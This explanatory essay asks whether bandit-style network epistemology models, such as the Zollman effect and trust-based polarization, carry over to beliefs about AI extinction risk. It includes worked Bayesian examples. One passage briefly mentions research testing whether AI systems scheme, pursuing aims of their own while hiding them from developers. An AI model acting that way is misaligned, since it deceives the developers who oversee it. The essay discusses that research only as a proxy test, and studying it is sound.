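# Do bandit-style network models apply to beliefs about risks that cannot be tested?

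## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Doctors who have to choose between two treatments can learn which is better by using them and comparing results, and in time most of them settle on one. People who have to judge whether advanced AI will end humanity cannot learn the answer this way, because nobody would be left to learn from it if it did. They have arguments, analogies and experiments on existing systems, and they must decide what to build, fund or forbid before anyone can see the outcome.

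Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of contacts within a group affects what its members come to believe. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and psychologists work on it, often by simulating communities. Each simulated person, or agent, starts with a belief and a rule for revising it, and the researchers vary who hears from whom. The best-known of these models resemble the doctors' case. Agents choose repeatedly among options with unknown success rates, and they learn about an option by trying it. This is called a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old slang name for a slot machine, and the options are called "arms". What an agent sees after trying an arm is feedback, meaning a result whose probability depends on whether the belief in question is true.

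The belief at issue is that advanced AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse (the existential claim). Bandit models have produced some striking conclusions about which communities get things right, but it is not obvious that any of them hold for a belief like this one.

### Credence and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For working out how evidence should change it, odds are easier to handle: a credence of 0.75 is odds of 0.75 to 0.25, or 3. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

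odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, however vivid the evidence is.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old, well-understood treatment and a new one. One of them has a credence of 0.66 that the new treatment is better, so she tries it, and the trial goes slightly badly. A result like hers has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the likelihood ratio is two thirds. Her odds fall from about 1.94 to 1.29, a credence of 0.564. (Zollman prints 0.5621, but the correct value from his figures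 is 0.564.) She still favours the new treatment and would keep testing it. Then a colleague reports an equally poor trial. She multiplies her odds by two thirds again, her credence drops to 0.463, and she goes back to the old treatment.

In Zollman's story the new treatment is better, and the two bad trials were bad luck that happens 16 times in 100. All four researchers now have credences below a half, so they all use the old treatment, which gives them no information about the new one. If one of them had not heard her colleague's result, she would have run another trial and might have found the mistake. This is the idea behind the Zollman effect, the finding that in some bandit models a sparsely linked community reaches the truth more often, though more slowly, than a fully linked one.

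Multiplying ratios in this way is valid only if each trial is counted once. Suppose the researcher hears about one bad trial from three friends and takes it for three trials. Her credence falls to 0.365 instead of 0.564. This double counting can happen without anyone being dishonest, if the same news reaches her by several routes through the network.

Under Bayes' rule, anything that is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other can count as evidence, whether or not it comes from a trial on patients. People do revise their credences about AI without feedback. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave 89 people the same questionnaire before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions at Harvard, built around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand,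 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. The size of the shift is a poor guide to the public at large, because these people chose to attend and Soares is a co-author of the book. Still, attendees did change their estimates in response to talk, before any outcome could show which of them had moved in the right direction.

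### Networks

An epistemic network is a set of agents and the links along which they pass evidence, opinions or arguments. Three shapes are common. In a ring, each agent is linked only to the two agents beside it. In a star, one central agent is linked to all the others, who are linked only to it. In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other agent.

With ten agents, the ring has 10 links, the star 9 and the complete network 45. The ring and the star are about equally sparse, but news takes up to five steps to reach everyone in the ring and at most two in the star. All news in the star passes through the central agent, whose errors reach everyone. In the ring and the complete network, unlike in the star, every agent has the same number of links, so no agent has a wider reach than any other.

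The information people share matters as much as the number of links between them. The researcher above heard a result in enough detail to assign it a likelihood ratio. If her colleague had said only "I don't think it works", she would have had to guess what he was basing this on, including whether he had run a trial or was repeating something he had heard. People often communicate about AI risk in this way, sharing probabilities and verdicts but only sometimes their reasons.

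### What "cannot be tested" may mean

People call the existential claim untestable in at least three senses, and they call for different treatment.

One reason a risk may be untestable is that no result will ever appear. Kestin and Soares asked about the risk from *unimpeded* AI development. If governments do impede it, nobody will ever find out what would otherwise have happened, as with many counterfactual questions.

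Another difficulty is that the result appears only after the decision, and the decision may not be repeatable. A farmer who tries a new seed, another of Zollman's examples, also waits a season for the harvest, but can use the result when sowing the next year. If developers build the systems that the existential claim concerns and the claim is true, nobody will be left to learn from the result. If the claim is false, people will survive and may gradually become confident that it was false, but only after they have made the choice they needed the knowledge for. A few good years would prove little in the meantime, since the danger may come from systems that nobody has built yet.

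In the remaining sense, people can test only a related claim. Such a proxy test bears on the existential claim without settling it, and it is possible because the claim has many parts. For a typical version to be true, developers must build systems that outperform people at the things that confer power, the systems must pursue ends that nobody intended, people must fail to notice or stop them, and the damage must be irreparable. Researchers can already test some of these parts, for example by checking whether AI systems "scheme", that is, pursue aims of their own while hiding this from their developers. They cannot test whether humanity as a whole would fail to recover.

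A proxy test can give much weaker evidence about a larger claim than about the question it tests directly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a test for scheming comes out positive with probability 0.8 if advanced systems will scheme and 0.2 if they will not, a likelihood ratio of 4. Now take someone who thinks that the existential claim can be true only if advanced systems scheme, and that even if it is false there is an even chance that they will scheme and people will cope. For her, a positive result has probability 0.8 if the existential claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is only 1.6. A positive result would raise a credence of 0.10 in the claim to 0.15, whereas a ratio of 4 would raise it to 0.31.

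That calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on what the test found, and in this case they do not. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports one group of researchers' warning that work on scheming may repeat the mistakes of ape-language research fifty years ago, when investigators who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. The group worries about confirmation bias in a small set of overlapping authors, but does not say that the risk is imaginary. Still, a proxy test gives feedback on part of the claim. Calling the whole claim untestable ignores this feedback, which is better than none even if people dispute it.

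### Bandits as one class of model among several

Bandit models are prominent in philosophical discussions of scientific communities, but they are only part of the field. Zollman's 2025 survey chapter, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, sorts the models by the learning problem that the agents face, and bandits make up one half of one class.

Zollman starts with information cascades, in which people with private evidence announce verdicts in turn, after hearing the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. In his example, everyone secretly draws three marbles from a bag of red and blue ones. Someone who draws two blue and one red, but has heard three people say "red", does best to say "red" too. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so from then on the announcements reveal nothing about anyone's marbles. The group can end up wrong even though each member reasoned correctly and the draws,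 taken together, pointed to the right answer.

In pooling models, people repeatedly move their opinions towards those of their neighbours, typically by taking an average. In the simplest versions no evidence arrives after the start, so the only question is how well the group combines what it already has. Other versions let evidence arrive later and let people trust some sources more than others. With both features, people can split into camps that trust only their own side.

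Contagion models treat an idea like an infection that spreads from people who have it to people who have not met it. Small changes in the rule for adopting an idea matter a great deal. If people adopt an idea after hearing it once, a star network, where everyone is linked only to a central agent, spreads it efficiently with few links. If they must hear it from two others, the idea cannot spread beyond the central agent, because no one else has more than one contact.

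Next is search, which includes bandit problems and landscape problems. In a landscape problem, agents look for the highest point on a terrain of hundreds or thousands of possible solutions. In Zollman's account, search is distinctive because an agent's beliefs determine what she tries, and what she tries determines what she learns next. The medical researchers gave up the better treatment this way. If results on the new treatment had kept reaching them whatever they prescribed, the two unlucky trials would have done no lasting harm.

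His last learning problem is the exchange of arguments. Agents hold reasons for and against a claim and try to persuade one another by sharing them. A community's argument pool is the set of arguments on both sides that it could in principle find. An agent's beliefs depend on which arguments from the pool have reached it.

Zollman cautions that no simple rule connects the shape of a network with the quality of its beliefs. The star network's performance varies even among the contagion models, which supports his point. Advice to connect people more or less therefore needs to specify the learning problem.

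*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models something closer to a dispute between worldviews. Its agents consider two theories of combustion at once, the old one, in which burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and the oxygen theory that replaced it. Each agent has beliefs about what each theory predicts and a credence in each theory, and can share either kind. In one run, half of the agents saw only how much gas a burning substance took up, and the other half saw only that the solid gained mass. When they shared their predictions but not their credences in the theories, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers came to favour oxygen. When they shared their credences too, both groups moved to oxygen. This may bear on any debate in which people trade conditional predictions ("if AI systems are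 like this, then that will follow") and remain as far apart as before. But these agents, too, receive a new observation of the world in every round, so the model still includes feedback even though it is not a bandit model.

### The charge against close-knit communities

The question matters in practice because many observers describe the people who work on AI extinction risk as a small, densely connected group. Transformer describes researchers and funders who share offices, friends and partners in a handful of cities, and warns of a bubble in which "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism (a philanthropic movement), longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", which sustains itself through recruitment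 and knowledge production that reinforce each other. A proposed code of research conduct, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), draws on their study to raise concerns about monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The forum post *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* describes the concern as one about "correlated mistakes".

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing, and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within AI safety or within AI ethics. However, co-authorship is only a rough proxy for who listens to whom.

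One possible explanation for all this is the bandit result, in which a community where everyone hears everything settles early, perhaps on an error. Participants in online discussions of AI risk cite this result, the Zollman effect, and some conclude that researchers should work in partly separate clusters. But that is close to the opposite of what Transformer recommends, which is more contact with outsiders and more scrutiny from them. In a bandit model, the divide between safety and ethics may also be useful, because a gap between two groups can keep a second approach alive. The shape of a network doesn't indicate which way its members are wrong, so a close-knit circle of people who dismiss the risk would face the same hazard.

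Zollman drew no general lesson from the four researchers. He offered the bandit model as a picture of a learning situation that some scientists face. The researchers' error became permanent because they stopped running the trials that could have corrected it. No such trial exists for the existential claim.

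## What models with visible results show

In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of people, such as farmers with a new seed, who learn which of two actions gives better results by trying them and watching their neighbours. Zollman applied the model to the philosophy of science in 2007, with scientists as the agents and rival methods as the actions. People who argue that researchers may do better by talking to each other less usually have his simulations in mind.

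### How the model runs

The agents know that the old arm succeeds half the time and that the new arm succeeds with probability either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, where e is a small number. Zollman sets the true rate at 0.5 + e, so the new arm is always the better choice, but the agents don't know this.

1. Each agent gets a random starting credence that the new arm is better, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
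2. Agents with a credence above a half choose the new arm, and the rest choose the old one.
3. Each agent uses the chosen arm n times and counts the successes.
4. Each agent sees her own count and the counts of the agents she has links to.
5. She updates her credence on all of these counts by Bayes' rule.
6. The agents return to step 2 and go on until either everyone uses the old arm or everyone has a credence above 0.9999 that the new one is better.

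A community that ends up using only the old arm has failed for good, because that arm succeeds half the time on either hypothesis.

The update in step 5 is simple. Suppose an agent hears of a batch of trials of the new arm. If the arm is the better one, each success had probability 0.5 + e and each failure 0.5 − e. If it is the worse one, the two probabilities swap places. Dividing the probability of the whole batch on one hypothesis by its probability on the other cancels most of the terms and leaves the likelihood ratio:

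((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e)) ^ (successes − failures)

The agent multiplies her odds that the new arm is better by a fixed ratio for each success she sees and divides them by it for each failure, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. Agents in this model draw no inference from each other's choices, although a neighbour who drops the new arm may have heard bad results from someone further away.

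Five assumptions do most of the work, and different results depend on different ones:

- Results are visible. Every trial ends in a success or a failure, which the agent and her neighbours see before they choose again.
- Results come repeatedly. There is always another round, and a mistake in one round leaves the agents able to take part in the next.
- Trials are independent. One outcome has no influence on another, so the agent may multiply the ratios.
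- All agents read the results alike. They give the same count the same likelihood ratio, whoever reports it.
- Belief decides who tests. Only agents who favour the new arm produce information about it.

### One unlucky trial

With e = 0.01, the new arm succeeds 51% of the time if it is better and 49% if it is worse. An agent with a credence of 0.60 tries it 1,000 times and gets 490 successes and 510 failures. Because she has 20 more failures than successes, the likelihood ratio is (0.51/0.49)^−20, or about 0.45. Her odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67 and her credence from 0.60 to 0.40, so she stops testing.

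A better arm averages 510 successes in 1,000 trials, but about 11% of the time it gives 490 or fewer. An agent who sees such a result makes no error in reasoning if she prefers the old arm, because it is the better bet on the evidence she has. Whether her unlucky result affects other agents depends on the network.

Suppose she is researcher A in a community of six, seated in a ring in alphabetical order, so that A sits between F and B. A, C and D start with credences above a half and test the new arm. A gets 490 successes. C and D get exactly 500 each, which gives a ratio of 1 and leaves everyone's credence where it was. In the ring, C and D go on to a second round and get the average result for a better arm, 510 each, with a ratio of about 2.2. The credences then develop like this:

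| Researcher | Start | Complete network, after round 1 | Ring, after round 1 | Ring, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In the complete network, A's result reaches C and D and lowers their credence in the new arm below one half, so nobody tests it again. In the ring, the result reaches only B and F, who weren't testing the new arm. C and D keep testing it, and their good results persuade E to join them. If the results stay average, B and F take up the new arm after the fifth round, and A returns to it after hearing of their successes in the sixth.

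These counts are made up, but the difference does not depend on them. With the same starting credences, the chance that the first round ends all testing is about 9% in the complete network and about 2% in the ring, because in the ring A has to be unlucky separately from C and D.

### Rings and complete networks

Bala and Goyal showed that if infinitely many agents are arranged in a line and each sees only the neighbours on either side, then under mild conditions on the starting credences the community is certain to settle on the better arm. In an infinite line, some agents will be lucky enough to keep trying the new arm. If everyone can also see a small "royal family", the community is no longer certain to settle on the better arm, because a run of bad results in the royal family can mislead the whole line at once.

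Zollman tested whether something similar happens in communities of realistic size. He compared the ring, the complete network, and the wheel, which is a ring with one agent linked to everybody, and ran 10,000 simulations for each size. The ring found the better arm most often but was the slowest, the complete network found it least often but was the fastest, and the wheel was in between on both measures. Adding agents made complete networks faster but rings and wheels slower.

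In the complete network, the failures can be explained without a simulation. All agents receive the same evidence, so it multiplies each agent's odds that the new arm is better by the same cumulative factor. Testing ends when that factor brings the most confident agent's credence below a half. If the new arm is better, the chance that the factor ever falls as low as 1/x is at most 1/x, and it is close to 1/x when the evidence comes in small pieces. So a community whose most confident member starts at 0.9, or odds of 9, has about a one in nine chance of dropping the better arm. Averaged over random starting credences, the failure rate for N agents is roughly 1/(N − 1), or 11% for ten agents.

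Simulations give similar results. With ten agents, 1,000 trials a round and a better arm that succeeds 50.1% of the time, the complete network finds the better arm in about 89% of runs and the ring in about 97%. With 100 agents, the formula gives a failure rate of 1%. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that with that many agents the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The complete network needed 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977.

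That last comparison depends heavily on the assumption that results come repeatedly. A community with only 20 rounds before it must decide could not benefit from the ring's extra reliability. However, the stopping rule exaggerates the delay because it requires every agent to reach near certainty, and many may be using the better arm long before then.

Zollman also examined every possible connected network of three to six agents. Among networks of six, density (the share of possible links that exist) predicted success better than any other common measure, with sparser networks doing better. Networks also did better when an agent's neighbours were less likely to be linked to each other. Unequal numbers of links made no difference, which suggests that the wheel's weaker performance comes from how many links it has rather than from its central agent. Four of the five most reliable networks of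 six would split into separate parts if they lost any one link.

He gives two reasons for this. First, after a disappointing round, about four times as many agents changed arms in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. Second, when only one agent was still testing, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have nobody testing in the next round. Agents who share all their results tend to have credences closer to a half at such moments, so one more bad result is enough to make the last tester stop.

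If the old arm is better, the community always settles on it eventually, because agents who wrongly favour the new arm keep using it, see it fail, and learn. The only lasting error the model allows is abandoning a new arm that is better, since agents who wrongly favour the old arm stop testing the new one and produce no evidence that could correct them. This asymmetry depends on results being visible and on agents' beliefs determining whether they test the new arm.

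### When the effect disappears

The better arm in Zollman's simulations succeeded 50.1% of the time, against 50% for the old one. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with larger differences. They ran at least 10,000 simulations per setting, with success rates up to 0.7, 1 to 6,000 trials a round, and communities of 4 to 100. They define the Zollman effect as the difference between the ring network's success rate and the complete network's.

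With six agents and 1,000 trials a round, the gap was about two percentage points at a success rate of 0.51 and effectively zero at 0.53 and above. The update rule explains why. The table below gives the likelihood ratio of an average result at each rate, and the chance that a batch of 1,000 trials has fewer than 500 successes and so favours the wrong option.

| Success rate of the better arm | Ratio of an average result | Chance that 1,000 trials point the wrong way |
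|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 1.008 | 46% |
| 0.51 | 2.2 | 25% |
| 0.53 | about 1,350 | 3% |

At a success probability of 0.501, a single batch is very weak evidence, so the community has to keep testing for a long time without giving up. At 0.53, one average result convinces nearly anyone who hears it. There are then few misleading results for a sparse network to block, so it only slows learning.

More trials in each round also shrink the gap. With ten agents and a rate of 0.51, it was widest at the smallest batches. The agents need roughly the same total amount of data whatever the batch size, but with small batches they reconsider their choice more often, each time after a short and possibly misleading string of results. The gap widens as a community grows to about ten agents, because a ring of four is not much sparser than a complete network of four. Beyond that size it shrinks, because a large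 community of, say, a hundred researchers produces so much data in a round that a misleading total is unlikely.

The benefit of size depends on trials being independent. A hundred researchers do better than ten if each adds new patients. But if they all recruit from the same district, where for some local reason the new treatment succeeds only 49% of the time, the pooled evidence will overwhelmingly favour the wrong answer. A larger or better-connected community would not prevent this, and a ring would reach the same wrong answer more slowly.

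Zollman wrote in 2007 that the ranking of the three networks stays the same whatever the difference between the arms. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse in this model, so he may be right in a strict sense, but over much of the range the networks differed too little for them to detect. They object mainly to using the result as advice, because a community would have to know how much the two arms differ to know whether fewer links would help, and that difference is what it is trying to find out. They add that a community can nearly always gain the same accuracy more easily by collecting more data or recruiting more researchers.

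This is a good argument against telling research communities in general to talk less, but a weaker argument that the effect is unimportant. The share of simulated settings in which an effect appears does not measure how often real researchers face such settings. Questions that stay open for decades are likely to be the ones with weak evidence, and a network can do more harm there than on easy questions.

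The advice to collect more data also assumes that more data can be collected. Rosenstock and colleagues reply that a community short of data is harmed most by ignoring its colleagues' results. An agent in the model does lose information, because she never updates on results from people she has no link to. But her neighbours may not see a run of misleading results elsewhere in the network and may go on testing, which gives her results that a fully linked community might never have produced.

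### Other ways to keep an option alive

In these models, people who keep working on the less popular option for long enough protect the community. Fewer links between people can keep that work going, and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) showed that strong opinions can too. Agents in that version can believe in any success rate between 0 and 1, and their beliefs work like a tally of imagined past trials. An agent who starts with 3 imagined successes and 2 failures expects a rate of 0.6. After a real batch of 490 successes in 1,000 trials, she has 493 in 1,005, or 0.49, and stops testing. An agent who starts with 3,000 successes and 2,000 failures also expects 0.6, but the same batch lowers her estimate only to 0.58, so she keeps testing.

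Stubbornness on this scale looks unreasonable in an individual, but it can help the group because the stubborn agent's results reach everyone else. Too much of it harms the group. When Zollman combined extreme starting beliefs with limited information, the community never reached agreement.

In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared reducing connectivity with four other ways of avoiding premature consensus on difficult problems: changing the size of the community, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods, and weak ties. They also found that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources. This supports Rosenstock and colleagues on the practical question but does not contradict Zollman's basic point about hard problems.

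Zollman's 2025 survey explains why communities may nonetheless explore too little: a person who tries an option that looks inferior bears the likely loss alone, while everybody learns from the result. Zollman lists several other mechanisms that can preserve variety in simulations, including confirmation bias and ignoring parts of the community, but warns that some of them are especially likely to leave the community polarized. In experiments where people solve search problems, limiting information has also sometimes helped the group.

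*Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) also reports harm from unlimited exchange, in another setting. Exchanging information without limit could make a simulated group's beliefs less accurate, even though its agents sought the truth, cooperated, and processed information perfectly. This was especially so when agents mixed mainly with others like themselves.

### Who does the testing

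The Zollman effect depends most directly on the assumption that belief decides who tests, and several variations on the model relax it.

Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which each of eight agents usually takes the arm with the best record so far but sometimes tries the other one. The ring did better than the complete network when agents rarely explored, and worse when they explored often. Rosenstock and colleagues illustrate the two cases with exploration rates of 5% and 35%. If all eight agents currently prefer the worse arm, the chance that at least one of them tries the better arm in a given round is about a third at the 5% rate and about 97% at the 35% rate. At the higher rate, testing of the better arm hardly ever stops, even after a run of bad results, and agents gain by hearing all the evidence. Here too, the differences between networks faded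 as the better arm became more obviously better.

Better-connected communities also do better in a model by Holman and Bruner, in which biased agents try to sway the community towards their own view. Rosenstock and colleagues cite this model as a further exception.

Evidence may also arrive regardless of what anyone believes, as in the combustion model of Hallgren and colleagues. In one run, sixteen agents in a complete network first observed burning solids losing mass and came to favour the phlogiston theory. From round 80 onwards, the solids gained mass instead. The new observations first had to outweigh the earlier support for phlogiston, so the agents went through a period of uncertainty before moving to the oxygen theory. This fully connected community could reverse itself because favouring phlogiston had not stopped it from seeing the evidence for oxygen.

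Conformity can also keep agents from testing what they believe, but with less helpful results. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) studies agents who tend to copy their neighbours' actions. This generally made communities less successful, and in some networks it allowed them to stay divided in both belief and action. Part of the reason is that a researcher who privately favours the new arm but uses the old one to fit in produces no evidence about the new arm for anyone, including herself.

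### Agents who distrust those who disagree

In the models so far, everyone who sees a result gives it the same weight. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) drops that assumption and keeps the others. Its motivating case is Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some physicians believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and needs long treatment, while most believe the lasting symptoms have other causes. Both camps want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each regards the other's evidence as unreliable. The minority accuses the majority of serving industry interests, and the majority regards the minority as quacks.

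The simulated agents face the same two arms as before, and every agent hears from every other. The difference is that an agent gives less weight to a colleague's result the further his credence is from her own. O'Connor and Weatherall express this with Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for evidence that one is unsure of. In their main version the result is that the agent moves only part of the way towards the credence she would have reached if she had trusted the report completely. The part is

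1 − d × m

where d is the distance between the two credences and m sets how fast trust declines. If d × m is 1 or more, she ignores the report.

Say m is 2, and an agent with a credence of 0.40 hears of 510 successes in 1,000, with e = 0.01 as before. If she trusted the report fully, she would move to 0.60. If it comes from a colleague at 0.60, their credences are 0.2 apart, so she goes 60% of the way, to 0.52, which is enough to make her try the new arm. If it comes from a colleague at 0.85, she goes only a tenth of the way, to 0.42. A report from a colleague at 0.95 has no effect on her. Yet that colleague's credence may be so high because he has seen the most successful trials.

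This can widen the gap between people who began with fairly similar beliefs, even when good evidence reaches them both. O'Connor and Weatherall describe two agents with credences of 0.6 and 0.3. The first tests the new arm and gets good results, and both raise their credences, perhaps to 0.88 and 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent trusts the next good result less than she trusted the last one.

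They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with 2 to 20 agents, up to 100 trials a round, success rates from 0.501 to 0.8, and m from 0 to 3. Overall, 40% of runs ended with everyone favouring the better arm, 10% with everyone favouring the worse one, and 50% in a lasting split. They caution that these shares depend on which settings are included, and a single permanent dissenter counts as a split. The direction of the result is much more reliable than the percentages. More distrust led to more splits and left more of the agents in a split community on the wrong side. When trust was low enough, communities split in almost every run even if the new arm was plainly better, whereas Zollman's result goes away when the evidence is strong.

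The split lasts because agents whose belief in the new arm is below 0.5 use the old arm, so they get no results from the new one, and their beliefs are too far from the believers' for them to accept the believers' results. With m at 2, anyone at or below 0.49 ignores a colleague who has reached 0.99. The split could not last if the sceptics had to test the new arm themselves, because agents always fully trust their own results.

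When distrust is milder (m = 1), agents always give some weight to everyone's results. All communities in this case eventually agreed, but they took two to three times as long on average as communities without distrust. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also reports that discounting good evidence delays a correct consensus among rational inquirers.

O'Connor and Weatherall got similar results with other formulas for the decline of trust, provided that agents stopped listening entirely beyond some distance. When agents always had a little influence on each other, the camps eventually came together, but this could take so long that the community was still divided for practical purposes.

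## Fitting a bandit model to a risk without feedback

In Zollman's model, researchers can try a treatment, see what happens and try again. Applying the model to the existential claim requires deciding what an arm is, who pulls it and what they see afterwards. Nobody seems to have published a bandit model of a network of people forming beliefs about existential risk. The closest models are a toy model from an internet forum, which has a single reasoner, and some economic models in which one planner decides how fast to adopt a dangerous technology. An arm could be a policy whose results stay hidden, the building of a system that might kill everyone, a line of research, or an experiment on a related question. How well the bandit results apply depends on which of these the arm is.

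### Arms with hidden results

Suppose the arms are two policies, fast AI development and AI development under heavy restrictions, and the agents want to know which one leaves humanity safer. They choose between the policies, but the outcome comes only after the last round, so they have no successes to update on. The observation that nothing has happened yet is equally probable whichever policy is better. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and every credence stays the same.

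The network then makes no difference. Ten agents with random starting credences split roughly in half and stay split, and the chance that all ten happen to agree is about 0.2% in both a ring and a complete network. The Zollman effect cannot occur here because it depends on a sparse network limiting the spread of misleading results, and there are no results.

Real people do change their minds about hidden outcomes, because they get evidence in other ways. The forum model includes one of these ways, which comes from a discussion of Garfinkel (2022), *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. Garfinkel noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Climate researchers have partly validated models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts. People who study misaligned AI have abstract arguments in ambiguous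 terms, rough analogies, present-day systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and a single data point, the evolution of human intelligence. Garfinkel thinks that someone who has just heard the case for one of the more plausible risks may reasonably believe there is about a 10% chance that it is a major threat. If she could resolve her uncertainty, she would have a 90% chance of ending up less worried.

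One reader compared this to a bandit problem. A reply in the thread accepted the comparison only in part, because in a bandit problem pulling an arm is also how you learn about it, whereas people can study a risk without working to reduce it, or work to reduce it without studying it. The reply proposed a different game, in which each slot machine has a 10% chance of always paying and otherwise never pays. The player never sees a payout, but one machine has a model number, so she can call the manufacturer and ask about it, while the other is blank.

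Nine times in ten, she learns that the labelled machine doesn't pay. She still gives the blank one a 10% chance of paying, which is better than none, so she should put her coins there. Pulling a lever stands for working on a risk, and a paying machine stands for a risk that is real. Her concern has therefore settled on the risk she could not research, though she has made no mistake. She also knows that the blank machine probably doesn't pay.

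Her choice is rational only if the two prizes are similar and a pull achieves about as much on either machine. The second condition may fail for real risks, since people who cannot analyse a danger may also be bad at reducing it. If her research leaves a 1% chance that the labelled machine pays, work on the blank one has to be at least a tenth as effective as work on the labelled one to be worth choosing.

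The player must also have few machines to choose from. Another participant in the thread pointed out that if payouts have nothing to do with how easily people can research a machine, a player with enough machines will eventually find one that certainly pays, and can forget the blank one. The reply was that few risks look plausible on a first hearing: perhaps nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. With five researchable machines besides the blank one, the chance that none of the five pays is 59%, and with twenty it falls to 12%. The story therefore holds up reasonably well only if the list is short. The objector suggested another reason for the focus on AI, that societies stop activities once they know them to be dangerous, while the uncertain ones continue.

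The 10% starting credence is the condition that matters most. A commenter thought that for about 99% of the ideas that provoke a reaction of "maybe that could be huge", further thought would lower his credence to about 1%, and for the rest it would raise it to certainty, which implies a starting credence of about 2%. He allowed that the figure could rise to 10% if many people who had thought hard about a risk were still worried. Another commenter thought that 50% might be reasonable for any technology more powerful than humans. Garfinkel called the 10% somewhat arbitrary and meant it only for the most plausible risks. For something like the collapse of honeybee populations, he thought it reasonable to start below 1%.

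In a bandit with visible results, a dispute like this would matter less over time, because enough shared results outweigh almost any starting credence. When the risk can't be tested, someone who starts at 2% and someone who starts at 50% stay there until they get another kind of evidence.

### An arm whose bad result ends the series

Perhaps people will see results, at least good ones. Suppose an arm is building and running a powerful AI system. If the technology is dangerous, each trial has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and if it isn't, every trial is safe. Someone starts with a credence of 20% that it is dangerous, then sees ten safe trials. The probability of that result is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, if the technology is dangerous, and 1 if it isn't. Her odds that it is dangerous fall from 0.25 to 0.087, a credence of about 8%.

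| Safe trials | Credence that the technology is dangerous | Chance, as judged at the start, of a catastrophe by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 13% | 8% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% |
| 20 | 3% | 18% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 19.7% |

The reassurance in the middle column comes with the risk in the right column. Before the trials start, someone with a credence of 20% has to expect a 13% chance that the first ten will include the catastrophe. In Zollman's model, agents who wrongly favour the new arm soon see it fail and switch back, but here nobody switches back after the failure, so the error his agents always corrected becomes the worst one. The opposite error also persists, because people who fear a safe technology and never try it get no evidence that it is safe.

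The network matters less than in an ordinary bandit model, because all the agents see the same record. A catastrophe that kills everyone affects them all whatever their links, and they can all see when none has happened. A bandit community benefits from a few people who persist with an arm that the others have dropped, but if each trial endangers everyone, a single optimist is enough to expose the whole community. Suppose ten developers independently form credences, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that the technology is dangerous, and each goes ahead if its own is below 20%. Their average credence is about 50%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is 89%. Isolating groups from each other to preserve disagreement is reasonable when the arms are medical treatments, but it would be a bad idea here.

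Safe trials are also evidence only if they test systems that could carry the danger. If the danger comes only from systems above some level of capability, ten safe trials with weaker systems are certain on both hypotheses, so they should not change her belief. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that weaker systems would already carry the 10% hazard if the technology were dangerous. Ten safe trials then take her from 20% to about 14% instead of 8%. No number of further safe trials with weaker systems can bring her below 11%, because they can only rule out the possibility that the weaker systems are dangerous.

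### Whether survivors may count their survival

The fall from 20% to 8% assumes that people may treat their own survival as evidence about the risk. Some philosophers deny this, or at least think the inference needs a correction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from its past frequency will systematically underestimate the kinds that destroy observers, because nobody is around to record them. On the extreme version of this view, survivors of the ten trials were bound to see ten safe trials whichever hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their credence should still be 20%.

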